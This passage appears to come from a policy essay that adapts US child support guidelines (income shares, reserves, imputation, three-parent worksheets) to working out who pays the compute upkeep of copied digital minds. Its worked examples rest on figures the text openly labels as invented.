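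The invented server costs could arise as follows. At each step, the chips spend 18 milliseconds reading the weights and 10 milliseconds on each mind's own state. A step takes 28 milliseconds for one mind and 38 for two, so two minds sharing the server each run at 74 per cent of ordinary speed and need 475 clock hours for 350 hours of experience. The server has two chips, so this uses 950 accelerator-hours, which cost $1,900 for both minds.

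The same reasoning gives the monthly cost for any number of minds, if the host can add chips and spread the work over them without waste:

```
shared cost = $900 + $500 × number of minds
```

Of the $1,400 it costs to run one mind alone, $900 pays for reading the weights, which minds on the same server can share, and $500 pays for what belongs to that mind alone. As more minds share the server, the cost per mind approaches $500. Sharing can therefore save at most $900 per mind, or about 64 per cent.

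Copies of the same mind also share a past. If two copies still have the original's last conversation in their context, the host can store that part of the cache once for both. This saving matters less as each copy has more experiences of its own.

Learning could reduce the savings further. If a copy learns by keeping notes, its weights stay the same and it can still share them. If it learns by changing its weights, the host has to store those changes separately. This costs little if the changes are small, but a heavily retrained copy might need a full set of its own. An emulated brain would probably need its own set eventually, since a brain learns largely by changing the connections between its cells. Two emulations might be cheap to run together when the copy is made, but several years later they might cost nearly twice as much as one.

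The savings from sharing hardware also depend on the copies running at the same time and at about the same speed. If the accounting firm's original works during the day and the idle copy prefers to run at night, when its friends are online, the chips have to read the weights separately for each. A rule requiring copies to share hardware would therefore restrict when they could live their lives, so a guideline should count only the savings available on a schedule the copy accepts.

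### From one copy to ten

Under most guidelines, each additional child adds less to the total than the one before. California calculates support for one child and multiplies it by 1.6 for two children, 2.0 for three, and so on, rising to 2.86 for ten. The table below applies these multipliers to the $2,500 that the state's formula gives for one copy on the invented incomes. The last column divides the shared cost equally among the copies, assuming they all share hardware with one another but not with the original.

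| Copies | Multiplier | Total support | Support per copy | Shared cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $1,400 |
| 2 | 1.6 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $950 |
| 3 | 2.0 | $5,000 | $1,667 | $800 |
| 4 | 2.3 | $5,750 | $1,437.50 | $725 |
| 5 | 2.5 | $6,250 | $1,250 | $680 |
| 10 | 2.86 | $7,150 | $715 | $590 |

If the copies run on separate hardware, support per copy falls below the $1,400 each one needs once there are five. With ten, each gets about half of what it needs. The multiplier for nine copies is 2.844, so the tenth adds $40 to the total, enough to run it for ten hours a month.

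If copies share hardware, the support covers their costs up to a point. Ten copies that share cost $5,900, which is $1,250 less than the support for ten. If the multiplier stayed at 2.86 beyond ten copies, the support would cover 12, at $6,900, but not 13, at $7,400.

This works only if the copies stay together. Splitting the ten evenly between two hosts would raise the cost to $6,800, which the award would still just cover. Three hosts would cost $7,700, and the award would fall short. Ten copies on ten hosts would cost $14,000. A copier that sold some of the copies' contracts to different companies could therefore leave all ten short of money without reducing its own payments.

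The Judicial Council attributes the shrinking increases to the savings families make when children share bedrooms and wear hand-me-downs. But the studies behind the multipliers compare families with the same total spending, and a fixed budget would produce much the same pattern without any sharing. Suppose a family divides its money equally among its members. One child with two parents gets a third of it, two children get half, and ten get five-sixths, so the multipliers would be 1.5 for two children and 2.5 for ten. California's are slightly higher. Because the multipliers also reflect how many people are living on the same income, they do not show that a tenth child costs only a fraction of what the first did.

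The higher multipliers also rest on little evidence. Most of the studies stop at three children because few families in the survey have more. Of the 1,467 California households in Betson's sample, 34 had four children and only ten had five or six. One older literature review covers up to five children, and its multipliers (2.075 for four and 2.205 for five) are lower than California's.

### A thousand copies

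Families almost never have more than ten children, but a company could easily make more than ten copies. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts any system that looks like a candidate for moral concern, whether or not it is conscious. In the median case, he expects most to be companions and personal assistants, whose number depends on how many people want one. His highest totals come mainly from replacements for office workers and participants in simulations, and one company might run a great many of either.

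Caviola and Saad surveyed experts about digital minds, counting only those that have experiences. The median forecast was that within five years of the first such mind, digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. The forecast is conditional on the first one being a machine-learning system created by 2040, and the sample probably contains too many people who already think the subject important.

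California's table cannot reasonably be extended to a thousand copies. The last three increases in the multiplier are 0.063, 0.031 and 0.016, each about half the one before. If the increases kept halving, the multiplier would never rise above 2.876. A thousand copies would then get $7,190 in total, or $7.19 each, which buys less than two hours of experience a month. If each copy after the tenth instead added 0.016, as the tenth did, the multiplier would reach 18.7. Each copy would still get only $46.75, but the total of $46,750 would be more than four times the payers' combined income.

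The basic obligation for one copy is 25 per cent of the payers' income, so a multiplier above 4 would charge them more than their entire income. For ten copies, the obligation is 71.5 per cent. California's schedule divides a limited income, so it is not a useful guide to what a thousand copies would cost.

Even with perfect sharing, the halving rule would not cover the copies' costs. On the shared-cost equation, a thousand copies would need $500,900 a month. That is far less than the $1.4 million they would cost on separate hardware, but about 70 times what they would get under the halving rule. As long as each copy has some cost of its own, the total keeps rising with the number of copies, so a schedule that levels off will eventually provide too little.

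Delaware's basic need, which sets one amount for the household and another for each child, is a better model for a schedule that has to cover large numbers, because the hundredth child would add as much as the second. A guideline for copies could use the same structure, with $900 for the shared hardware and $500 for each copy, and a minimum of $1,400 for any copy that has to run alone. The actual amounts should come from metered costs, preferably for groups of several sizes. A host that runs a thousand copies can measure the cost of running ten, a hundred and a thousand, and check whether each added copy still costs $500 as caches fill the memory and the chips spend more time passing data to one another.

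## Counting what each payer can afford

On the invented figures, ten copies that share hardware cost $5,900 a month, and the copier, developer and host have $10,000 a month between them. That $10,000 is what remains "after taxes and running costs", and most of the difficulty is in calculating it. A court would have to decide what counts as income and how much of it each payer may keep, and some payers will have arranged to have very little income.

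### From gross income to net income

Gross income is what a payer receives before deductions, and net income is what remains after them. According to the Judicial Council of California, the state defines gross income broadly so as to capture everything a parent receives, except public assistance. A court then subtracts:

- income tax and social security contributions
- support that the parent already pays under another court order, or owes to other children without one
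- health insurance premiums for the parent and the children

The rules for these deductions aim to treat similar parents alike. Two single taxpayers with the same gross income have the same net income, even if one of them claims more deductions on a tax return. Net income does vary with family circumstances. Someone who works full time at California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour earns $2,929 a month. A single taxpayer keeps $2,458 of it, while a parent who files as head of household has $2,935, slightly more than the gross amount, because of tax credits for children.

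Washington's enforcement rules also define income broadly. *WSR 25-22-018* (Washington Department of Social and Health Services, 2025) counts interest, dividends, gains in property and the fair value of non-cash pay. Under a definition like this, a digital mind paid in accelerator-hours would have earnings. The rules mention corporations as employers that may have to withhold part of a parent's pay, but they offer little help in measuring a corporation's own ability to pay support.

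### A company that reports a loss

Suppose the developer's accounts for one month contain these invented figures:

- $50,000 in revenue
- $43,000 in wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs
- $9,000 in depreciation, an accounting charge for the falling value of its chips, which involves no cash payment
- $7,000 spent on new chips, of which $4,000 replaces worn-out ones and $3,000 adds capacity
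- 2,100 accelerator-hours during which its chips stood idle

Its means could be any of the following:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales alone | $50,000 |
| Reported profit | $50,000 − $43,000 − $9,000 | −$2,000 |
| Free cash flow | $50,000 − $43,000 − $7,000 | $0 |
| Cash after replacements | $50,000 − $43,000 − $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Idle compute | 2,100 accelerator-hours × $2 | $4,200 |

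Revenue is fairly hard to disguise, but most of it has already gone on wages and electricity. At Wisconsin's rate of 17 per cent, this developer would owe $8,500 of its revenue, but it has only $7,000 left after running costs.

Reported profit depends on how many years the company expects its chips to last, so two developers with identical chips and sales could report quite different profits. A guideline could set one standard chip lifetime for all developers, much as California evens out differences between tax returns.

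Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and investment, so a company can lower it by investing more. This developer has no free cash flow because it spent $3,000 on expansion. If that spending counted as a deduction, a payer could avoid supporting its copies for as long as it kept expanding. Likewise, a parent who put all their spare income into shares would still owe child support on that income.

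Deducting only the replacements gives $3,000, which is the developer's income in the main example. This looks like the fairest cash measure. It still needs some judgement, because one new chip may do the work of several old ones, and a company with mostly new chips has few to replace yet. Averaging over several years would help.

The idle compute would cover the basic needs of three copies even in a month when the developer had no free cash, so a company that holds chips rather than cash could contribute its share in accelerator-hours. Counting those hours as $4,200 of income is riskier, since they may have been idle because nobody would pay $2 an hour for them.

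None of these measures works well for a company that covers its losses with investors' money. A developer that raised $1 million and lost $50,000 a month would show no income for 20 months, though it could easily support a copy throughout. Federal rules require states to consider evidence of ability to pay besides income, and a large bank balance seems to qualify.

### How much a low-income payer keeps

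Each state decides how much a low-income payer needs to live on. Most use a self-support reserve tied to the federal poverty guideline for one person, which is $1,330 a month in 2026. Arizona uses its minimum wage instead.

| Jurisdiction | Reserve | Amount a month |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 180% of the poverty guideline | $2,394 |
| Arizona | 80% of full-time minimum wage | $2,101 |
| New Jersey | 150% of the poverty guideline | $1,995 |
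| District of Columbia | 130% of the poverty guideline | $1,729 |

Each poverty-based amount is the given percentage of the 2026 poverty guideline. The Judicial Council gives $2,348 for Washington, which matches the 2025 guideline. Washington raised its reserve from 125 per cent on 1 January 2026. The increase resulted from more than nine months of meetings and two public forums, according to the Washington Department of Social and Health Services' *Child Support Schedule Workgroup Report*. The District of Columbia has kept its reserve at 130 per cent for over a decade.

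Arizona caps the order at the payer's income minus the reserve. The Judicial Council gives the example of a parent of three with $3,000 a month, whose share of the children's support would be $958. Subtracting the $2,101 reserve leaves $899, which is what the parent owes. The reserve would not lower the order for a parent with $4,000, whereas the Melson formula subtracts a reserve from every payer's income.

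California has no reserve. It reduces the order by a percentage that shrinks as the payer's income approaches full-time minimum wage, which is $2,929:

```
largest reduction = support × ($2,929 − payer's net income) ÷ $2,929
```

If a parent has $2,500 a month after tax and their only child lives full time with the other parent, who has no income, the ordinary formula gives $488. The payer's income is $429, or 14.6 per cent, below the threshold, so the order can fall by up to the same percentage, or $71, to $417. A payer with no income could owe nothing. Courts presume that the reduction applies, though someone can argue that it would be unjust in a particular case.

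After paying $417, this parent has $2,083 left, which is $21 less than the median rent in California in 2024. Washington's reserve would cut the same $488 order to $106. The District of Columbia's reserve would leave the order at $488, because the parent would still have more than $1,729 after paying it.

A generous reserve for the payer can leave too little money for the child. New Jersey therefore applies the payer's reserve only if the custodial household also has income above the reserve. A Washington State Legislature bill lists what courts should consider, including whether the custodial household would have too little for the child's basic needs and which household would suffer more. A copy may have no household to support it, so a rule like New Jersey's would protect it better than a reserve that always takes priority.

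### Reserves for companies and for digital minds

The Melson calculation for the invented copy gave each payer a $1,000 reserve. This is probably too generous for a company, because its income is counted after running costs and it has no separate food or rent to pay for. Without the reserves, the three parties would have $10,000 available for support instead of $7,000.

There is still some reason to leave a company a reserve, since one that goes bankrupt after a bad month will stop paying altogether. But a company needs to build its reserve only once, whereas people have to eat every month. A guideline could let the company set aside, say, one month's running costs and then count all its later income.

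If companies did get monthly reserves, they could multiply them by splitting up. A developer with an income of $3,000 a month might split into three subsidiaries with $1,000 each, and all of its income would be protected. Each corporate group should therefore have only one reserve.

A copier that is a digital mind has a subsistence need of its own. If it is the same kind of mind as its copy, it needs 700 accelerator-hours a month, which cost $1,400. A $1,000 reserve would buy only 250 of the 350 hours of experience in its basic need. Its reserve should be set in accelerator-hours, so that the dollar amount changes with the price of compute. The court would also have to check that the copier had not already subtracted its own upkeep from its reported income, since the reserve would then deduct that upkeep a second time.

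It is less clear whether such a copier should keep more than its copy gets. With a reserve on Washington's scale, 180 per cent of basic need, the copier would keep $2,520 before the copy received anything. That would be hard to justify when the two minds were identical last week. Even a reserve equal to basic need favours the copier when money is short. If the copier earned $2,000 a month, it would keep $1,400 and the copy would get $600, enough for 150 hours.

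An equal split would give each of them 250 hours. But if the copier has to work 300 hours to earn the $2,000, it could no longer earn that much, and both would soon have less. The copier's reserve should at least pay for the hours it works.

### When someone else's income raises the bill

Under California's formula, as the earlier case of a parent with $2,500 a month showed, a poor payer can owe more because the recipient has money. The Judicial Council gives another example, in which both parents work full time at the minimum wage:

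| | Recipient has no income | Recipient takes home $2,935 |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's take-home income | $2,458 | $2,458 |
| Combined income | $2,458 | $5,393 |
| Rate | 19.5% | 25% |
| Payer's share before the reduction | $478 | $614 |
| Order after the low-income reduction | $401 | $515 |

(One passage in the review describes the payer as working 33 hours a week, but the amounts fit only full-time pay.)

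California sets lower rates for couples with a combined income of up to $5,000. The second income pushes the couple above that limit, so the payer loses the lower rate without earning any more.

The problem existed before September 2024, but only for payers with $800 a month or less, so it was easy to overlook. Under the new percentages, it can affect payers who earn ordinary wages. Nobody yet knows how often it happens, because the case files that California's reviewers examined predate the change.

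The proposed remedy is to calculate support twice, once with the recipient's actual income and once as if it were zero, and charge the lower amount. The payer in the example would owe $401. North Carolina already does this. Colorado applies its lowest income bands to the payer's income alone, and Michigan's formula moves gradually from its low-income rules to its ordinary ones.

A small host could raise a copier's bill in the same way. Suppose a copier has $2,500 a month and its copy runs on a host with no income. The copier owes $417, as in the earlier example. If it moves the copy to a host with an income of $1,000, their combined income rises to $3,500, the rate rises from 19.5 to 21.4 per cent, and the copier owes $457. The copier would therefore have a reason to choose a host with no income, and such hosts are the most likely to go out of business.

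The host in the main example has the same problem. Based on its own income of $1,000, it would owe $177 before any low-income reduction, but the other parties' incomes raise this to $250. Charging the lower amount would be fairer to the host, but the copy would receive $73 less a month. The Melson formula avoids this problem because it starts from a fixed need, so an additional payer covers part of that need and reduces what everyone else owes.

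### Income that a payer could have

Some payers have little income because they hide it or choose not to earn it. Courts in every state can respond by imputing income. The Judicial Council reports that guidelines typically allow this when a parent:

- is unemployed, or earns less than they could, by choice
- owns assets that produce little income but could produce more
- lives better than their reported income would allow
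- fails to take part in the case or to disclose their finances

Massachusetts courts "impute" income that they find a parent has but did not report, and "attribute" income that a parent could be earning but is not.

Imputed income has to reflect the parent's actual circumstances, so child support agencies must take reasonable steps to gather evidence, such as interviewing both parents and searching electronic records. They must also record the facts behind the amount. The federal child support office said that simply assuming a state's median wage would not comply. Even an agency that knows nothing else about a parent usually has an address, which it can use to learn something about local jobs and pay.

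Imputing income to a parent often goes wrong because the parent does not earn that much. A court that assumes full-time work at California's minimum wage credits a single taxpayer with $2,458 a month, but private-sector employees in the state work an average of 33.3 hours a week, which would bring in $2,089 at that wage. Until 2026, California's local agencies had to ask for orders based on full-time minimum wage when they did not know a parent's income. In Wisconsin, Cancian, Cook and Meyer (2019) found that compliance was 31 per cent for parents with imputed income and 72 per cent for others, though parents whose income a court has to guess may be less likely to pay anyway.

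A court could measure earning capacity more precisely for a host with idle chips. Suppose the host in the example has five chips, which provide 3,600 accelerator-hours a month, and rents out half of those hours for $3,600. Electricity and other costs of use come to 50 cents an hour, or $900, and fixed costs are $1,700, leaving the host an income of $1,000.

If similar hosts rent out only 75 per cent of their time, this host could expect to rent 900 of the other 1,800 hours. At $1.50 an hour after costs, that adds $1,350 and brings the host's income to $2,350. A careless court might instead impute another $3,600 for all 1,800 hours.

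Whether the host counts as underemployed depends on whether the test uses revenue or income after costs. Under one of North Dakota's tests, a parent is underemployed if they earn less than 60 per cent of what similar workers earn. This host takes in 67 per cent of the revenue of similar hosts, so it would not be underemployed by that measure, but it would be by income after costs, which is only 43 per cent of theirs.

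A host may also have a good reason for the idle time. Minnesota does not treat a parent as voluntarily underemployed if the situation is temporary and will lead to higher income. A host that shuts down for a month to install better cooling could rely on a similar exception. Unfortunately, a host that keeps chips off the market to push up the price could rely on it too.

Courts could avoid much of this by asking the host for use of its idle chips instead of a payment based on rent it never earned. A host can run a copy on those chips without first finding a customer, whereas an unemployed parent cannot turn spare hours directly into groceries. The 1,800 idle hours would meet the basic needs of two copies and cost the host about $700.

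A court imputing income to a digital mind could wrongly assume that the mind should work all 720 hours of a month because it might be able to do so without tiring. But if the mind's reserve pays for only 350 hours of experience, it cannot work longer than that. Any imputed working hours should fit within the runtime that the copier can afford and leave some of that runtime for things other than work.

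Money that a company moves to an affiliate is a form of hidden income. Suppose the developer pays its parent company a new licence fee of $2,500 a month. Its income falls from $3,000 to $500, which is below its $1,000 reserve, so under the Melson formula it owes nothing and the copier has to cover the whole basic need. If an unrelated company would have charged $300 for the same licence, the court could add back the other $2,200 and treat the developer's income as $2,700.

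To do this, the court would need the licence contract, the group's accounts and the prices that unrelated customers pay. The Judicial Council suggests two improvements to California's procedure that would help. One is to accept public wage data as evidence, and the equivalent here would be published prices for chips and licences. The other is to require courts to record their findings about earning capacity, so that a later court can tell whether circumstances have changed.

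### Limits on garnishment

Garnishment means taking money from a worker's pay before the worker receives it. For child support, federal law limits it to between 50 and 65 per cent of disposable earnings, depending on whether the worker supports another spouse or child and whether they are behind on payments. Disposable earnings are what remains after legally required deductions, such as tax. When deciding whether to deviate from the guideline, California judges can now also consider whether an order would exceed half of the payer's net income.

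The federal limit protects workers' earnings, so a company would need its own rule. If the same percentages applied to the invented incomes, the copier could lose between $3,000 and $3,900 a month. Either amount would support two copies, with money left over. The host could lose between $500 and $650 of its $1,000, all of which the $1,000 reserve would have protected. A percentage limit therefore gives the poorest payers little protection. Washington uses both a reserve and a 45 per cent limit.

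### A test before copying

The same figures can show how many copies the parties can afford before anyone makes them:

```
copies = payers' total income above their reserves ÷ basic need
       = ($5,000 + $2,000 + $0) ÷ $1,400
       = 5
```

This assumes that the copies share nothing. If they all shared hardware, the parties could afford 12, at $6,900 a month, but only for as long as the copies stayed together. The result also depends on whose income counts and how much each payer keeps:

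| Assumption | Income above reserves | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $7,000 | 5 |
| No reserves | $10,000 | 7 |
| Copier is a digital mind with a $1,400 reserve | $6,600 | 4 |
| Only the copier's income counts | $5,000 | 3 |
| Copier loses all its income | $2,000 | 1 |

Five copies would use up the whole $7,000, leaving nothing for a standard-of-living share or for a bad month. A cautious regulator might allow only as many copies as the other parties could support if the copier could no longer pay. In this example, that is one copy. The regulator should also ask whether the developer and host have agreed to the copying, because a copier that can afford only three copies by itself would be committing their money if it made five.

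The developer may have other copies to support as well. Washington's rules give all of a parent's children a proportional share of the income available for support, even when a case concerns only one of them. Suppose the developer already supports ten copies elsewhere and must divide its $2,000 equally among all its copies, old and new. Four new copies would get $571 in total. Adding the copier's $5,000 makes $5,571, which is $29 less than they need, so the test would allow only three. To apply this rule, a regulator would need a register of every copy the developer supports, kept up to date even when several copiers apply on the same afternoon.

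## Dividing the amount among copier, developer and host

Most child support law assumes that a child has two parents, so it has no established way to divide support among a copier, a developer and a host. But a few American states now let a child have three or more legal parents, and some of those states have worked out how to divide support among all the parents. They usually divide it according to income. California also counts the child's time with each parent, and the equivalent for a copy is the share of its runtime that each party supplies.

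### Children with more than two legal parents

The Uniform Parentage Act is a model law that states can adopt. Its 2017 version lets each state either limit every child to two parents or allow courts to recognise more when that limit would harm the child. The Judicial Council of California counts seven states that allow more than two: California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Vermont and Washington.

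California has allowed a child to have more than two legal parents since 2013. Its Family Code requires courts to divide support among all the parents according to their incomes and their time with the child, and to depart from the result if it would be unjust. The code gives no formula for this, and no appeals court has ruled on the calculation. People who work with the guideline told the state's reviewers that they saw very few such cases and that the parents in them had reached agreements.

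A court has to decide who is a parent before it divides support. The Judicial Council gives the example of a same-sex couple who have a child using a sperm donor. The donor is active in the child's life but never lives with the child. The couple divorce, and the parent who has the child most of the time seeks support from both the former partner and the donor. If the court finds that the donor is a parent, the guideline treats him like any other parent who never lived with the child.

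Similarly, a court might decide that a developer that has never run the copy owes nothing. If the developer did owe upkeep, the court would count its income in the usual way.

### Worksheets with a column for each parent

Washington publishes a child support worksheet for three-parent families. It divides the basic obligation among the three parents in proportion to their incomes, then checks each share against the self-support reserve using only that parent's income. It splits health care, day care and other special costs in the same proportions and credits parents for any they have paid directly.

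Under Washington's instructions, families with more than three legal parents have to make their own worksheets. The accounting firm's copy would also need its own worksheet if it ran in two companies' data centres, because the copier, the developer and two hosts would then share the amount.

The child support division of Maine's attorney general's office made an unofficial worksheet for cases in which one of three parents is the main carer and the other two pay. Connecticut's proposed worksheet has columns for parents A, B and C and a box to show which one has custody. The proposal also requires the court to name the custodial parent who will receive the payments. A similar rule would be useful for a copy with several hosts.

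All three worksheets would divide the example's $2,500 as before, with $1,500 from the copier, $750 from the developer and $250 from the host.

Connecticut appears to have adopted its worksheet. On 24 February the General Assembly's Regulation Review Committee approved the whole regulation, with technical corrections, by 14 votes to none (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The Child Support Guidelines Commission's *State of Connecticut, Child Support Guidelines Commission Meeting* (2026) records a planned start date of 1 August 2026, which left time to reprogram the software that calculates support.

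The lawyer Pencu confirms in *Connecticut Increases Net Income Schedule for Child Support Guidelines* (2026) that the new guidelines took effect on 1 August, but she discusses only their income table. Another lawyer, Jimenez, describes the three-parent worksheet as part of the change. He calls Connecticut the first state to adopt formal three-parent guidelines. Whether that is correct depends on what "formal" means, since Washington already had its worksheet and California already had its statute.

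### How California counts time

California is the only state that builds each parent's timeshare into the basic calculation. For two parents and one child, the formula is:

```
CS = K × [HN − (H% × TN)]
```

CS is the support payment. HN is the higher earner's net monthly income, H% is the share of time the child spends with that parent, and TN is both parents' combined net income. K is the fraction of combined income that should be spent on the child.

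The formula is a shortened version of income shares. The child's whole budget is K × TN. The higher earner has HN ÷ TN of the income, so that parent's share of the budget is K × HN. While the child is with them, they are assumed to spend H% of the budget directly, which comes to K × H% × TN. What they still owe is the difference:

```
(K × HN) − (K × H% × TN) = K × [HN − (H% × TN)]
```

K starts from the state's income table, which gives 25 per cent for a combined income of $10,000. California then raises it because two homes cost more than one. It multiplies the table rate by 1 + H% if the higher earner has the child for half the time or less, and by 2 − H% otherwise. Both rules give a multiplier of 1.5 when two parents have equal time, but they give 1.33 and 1.67 when three parents have 33 per cent each, so the formula can't simply be extended to a third parent.

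The Judicial Council's draft review therefore offers a version for three parents, one of whom has the child most of the time. It calculates what each of the other two owes separately, using that parent's income and timeshare and the combined income of all three. The multiplier is 1 plus the timeshares of the two who pay.

In one of the review's examples, the parents have $3,000, $3,700 and $3,300 a month, and the child spends 60 per cent of the time with the first parent and 20 per cent with each of the others. With K at 0.35, the second and third parents owe $595 and $455. The total, $1,050, is what a single payer with their combined income and timeshare would owe. Under the same formula for copies, a developer could not reduce its bill by splitting into two companies, provided they did not get separate reserves.

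The review also has a "universal formula" for any number of parents:

```
support owed by each parent = K × [own income − (own timeshare × everyone's income)]
K = table rate × (2 − largest timeshare)
```

A positive result is what that parent must pay, and a negative result is what they should receive. If several parents are due money, each payer's amount is split among them in proportion to what they are due.

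### Dividing the copy's upkeep by runtime

The next table applies the universal formula to the invented incomes of $6,000 for the copier, $3,000 for the developer and $1,000 for the host.

| Runtime from host, copier and developer | K | Copier | Developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.25 | pays $1,500 | pays $750 | receives $2,250 |
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 0.30 | pays $1,200 | pays $900 | receives $2,100 |
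| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.35 | pays $1,400 | pays $350 | receives $1,750 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.35 | pays $0 | pays $350 | receives $350 |
| One third each | 0.417 | pays $1,111 | receives $139 | receives $972 |

A party pays if its share of the income is larger than its share of the runtime, and receives money if its share of the income is smaller. In the fourth row, the copier has 60 per cent of both, so it owes nothing beyond the runtime it supplies. The host has 10 per cent of the income but supplies 20 per cent of the runtime. The formula gives the host 0.35 × ($1,000 − $2,000), or −$350, so the developer pays it $350.

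Even a party that supplies most of the runtime can owe money. In a case from the review, one parent has $8,000 a month and 60 per cent of the child's time, while the other two have $1,000 and 20 per cent each. The richer parent owes each of them $350. Likewise, a large laboratory that ran a copy for most of its hours could owe money to two small hosts that ran it for the rest.

The payments should always balance, as they do in each row of the table. They don't balance in the review's illustration, where two parents are due $60 and $40 but the third owes $106. The Judicial Council attributes such gaps to rounding. Rounding the payments to the nearest dollar could not produce a $6 gap, but rounding the timeshares could. If the last row listed each party's share of the runtime as 33 per cent, the copier would owe about $42 more than the others were due. A host's meter can record exact hours,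 so a guideline for copies need not round the timeshares.

### What a second or third host costs

The total budget in the example is $2,500 when one host supplies all the runtime, but $3,500 when three parties supply 60, 20 and 20 per cent of it. The extra $1,000 comes entirely from California's multiplier.

For children, the multiplier accounts for duplicated costs such as a second bedroom. Most states assume that a child who divides their time equally between two homes costs 50 per cent more than a child in one home. Only California assumes smaller increases for smaller timeshares, so that a child who spends 20 per cent of their time in a second home costs 20 per cent more. The Judicial Council says the economic evidence doesn't support this.

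There is even less evidence about the cost of three homes. The three-parent version of the formula assumes that a child who spends 20 per cent of the time with each of two other parents costs no more than one who spends 40 per cent with a single other parent. The Judicial Council admits that it has no research or data to support this assumption. If a third home adds to the cost, the payers should owe more.

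The equivalent cost for a copy is easier to measure. At the invented prices, each additional host needs $20 a month to store the copy and $45 a month to provide an environment. Two additional hosts would add $130 a month, plus the cost of moving the copy's state between machines. A guideline could leave K at 0.25 and add these costs separately. If the runtime is split 60, 20 and 20 percent, the copier would then owe $1,000 and the developer $250, before the $130 is added.

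The multiplier also gives payers an odd incentive. If the copier takes over 20 per cent of the runtime from the host, as in the second row of the table, its payment falls by $300. If the copy uses only the 700 accelerator-hours of its basic need, the copier has to supply 140 of them, which would cost it $70 using idle chips that run at 50 cents an hour. The developer owes $150 more, although it has done nothing different.

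Some California courts reportedly handle three-parent cases informally by calculating each payer's support as if the other two parents were one person. The reviewers could not find a written example. Taken literally, this method would use a multiplier of 1.2 for the 60, 20 and 20 split, so the copier would owe $1,200 and the developer $300, instead of $1,400 and $350. The two methods differ only in how much they add for the cost of extra homes.

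A guideline must also specify which hours count toward timeshare. Suppose the host runs the copy for 350 clock hours at full speed, and the copier runs it for another 350 at quarter speed. Each provides half the clock hours, but the copier provides only 87.5 of the 437.5 hours the copy experiences, or 20 per cent. Experienced hours are therefore a better measure than clock hours.

Working hours are harder to classify. An accounting firm that runs its copy only to do accounts is paying for its own business, much as an employer pays for an office, so it would be strange to reduce the support it owes because the copy spends most of its time working. The firm could reasonably get credit for hours the copy is free to use as it likes.

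### When the host is only a paid supplier

A family that pays for day care does not expect the nursery to contribute to the child's upkeep. A data centre's operator could argue that it is in the same position, since it rents out machines and may not know that a mind is running on them.

If a court agreed, it would leave the host's $1,000 out of the calculation. Combined income would fall to $9,000 and the basic obligation to $2,250. The copier and developer would still owe $1,500 and $750, because California's rate is 25 per cent at both income levels. The copy would lose the host's $250, which would have paid for 62.5 hours of experience.

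The loss would fall on the copy alone, so the copier and developer would have no financial reason to challenge the host's claim. A guideline that divided a fixed need would give them one. If a $1,400 need were divided in proportion to income, ignoring reserves, the copier would owe $840, the developer $420 and the host $140. Without the host, the copier would owe $933 and the developer $467. The copy would still get $1,400, and the copier and developer would together save $140 a month by showing that the host owed support.

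Family law limits when someone who helps raise a child can be made a legal parent. The 2017 model act lets people who have acted as a child's parent ask a court to recognise them, but no one else can use that procedure to make them parents. Its drafters wanted to protect stepparents from unexpected obligations. But child support agencies have sometimes obtained orders against unwilling people who had presented a child as their own.

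A similar distinction might work for hosts. A data centre that rents out chips by the hour and has no say in what runs on them looks like a supplier. A company that advertises a permanent home for digital minds, chooses their environments and takes a share of their earnings looks more like a parent, even if it calls its charges rent.

### Reasons for charging one party more

Dividing the amount according to income helps the copy, which gets nothing from a bill that its payer can't afford. It also spreads the burden more evenly, because $420 a month matters less to a rich developer than to a host that is barely breaking even.

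Dividing the amount in proportion to income can make copying almost free for the copier. If the developer had an income of $1 million a month, the copier's share of the $1,400 need would be $8.34. An accounting firm that could make a thousand copies for $8,340 a month would have little reason to ask whether it needed them all. This is a good argument for making the copier pay more, since only the copier can prevent the cost by not making the copy.

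A copier might reply that the developer made a decision too. It built a mind that others can copy, and it could have forbidden copying in the licence or charged for each copy. This argument is strongest when the developer sells copying as a feature. But if the developer published the weights for anyone to download, making it pay towards every copy's upkeep would give it unlimited liability for strangers' decisions. It could still owe something for publishing the weights, perhaps a single payment into a fund for abandoned copies.

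Another possibility is to charge each party in proportion to its profit. Suppose the copy brings a monthly profit of $500 to the accounting firm, $1,000 to the developer through the licence, and $500 to the host through rent. They would then pay $350, $700 and $350 toward the $1,400 need. This seems fair while the copy is working, and it also charges a developer that earns well from copies it had no part in making.

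But profits stop when the tax season ends, so the guideline would have to count them over the copy's whole life. Even then, it would raise no money for the upkeep of a copy that someone made out of curiosity or loneliness.

The host controls the copy's conditions, which is a reason to charge it at least for the costs its own choices create. As an earlier example showed, running a two-chip copy at half speed can double its compute bill to $2,800 if both chips have to stay reserved. The copier can't fix this, and the copy may not be able to either. Charging the host for the extra $1,400 would give it a reason to schedule the copy properly. Charging it a share of the ordinary upkeep is riskier, because a host that pays part of the cost of every hour could save money by running the copy less.

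Family law already gives some weight to control in one sense, since California reduces the payments of parents who have the child more of the time. It gives almost no weight to the decision to have a child, and it counts profit only as income. That makes sense for parents, who usually create a child together and rarely do so for money, but neither is true of a firm that copies a worker.

### Weights and the order of payment

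A guideline could combine these reasons by giving each payer a weight:

```
payer's share = (weight × income) ÷ sum of (weight × income) for all payers
```

The next table shows several ways to divide the $1,400 need, ignoring reserves. The last column shows what the copier would owe if the developer had $1 million a month and the profits from the copy stayed the same.

| Rule | Copier | Developer | Host | Copier, with a very rich developer |
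|---|---|---|---|---|
| By income | $840 | $420 | $140 | $8 |
| By income, copier weighted three times | $1,145 | $191 | $64 | $25 |
| Half to the copier, half by income | $1,120 | $210 | $70 | $704 |
| By profit from the copy | $350 | $700 | $350 | $350 |
| Copier first, others only if it can't pay | $1,400 | $0 | $0 | $1,400 |

Tripling the copier's weight and charging it half the bill outright give similar results with the ordinary incomes. When the developer is very rich, the extra weight adds little to what the copier pays, but with the fixed half the copier still pays $704. A fixed part is therefore better for discouraging careless copying. There is no evidence on whether that part should be a half, a third or some other fraction.

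The last row puts the payers in order. Some states have a similar rule for grandparents. In Hawaii, for example, if an unmarried minor has a baby and cannot fully support it, the minor's parents can be liable. A developer is a little like a grandparent to a copy that someone else made, because it produced the original but did not decide to copy it.

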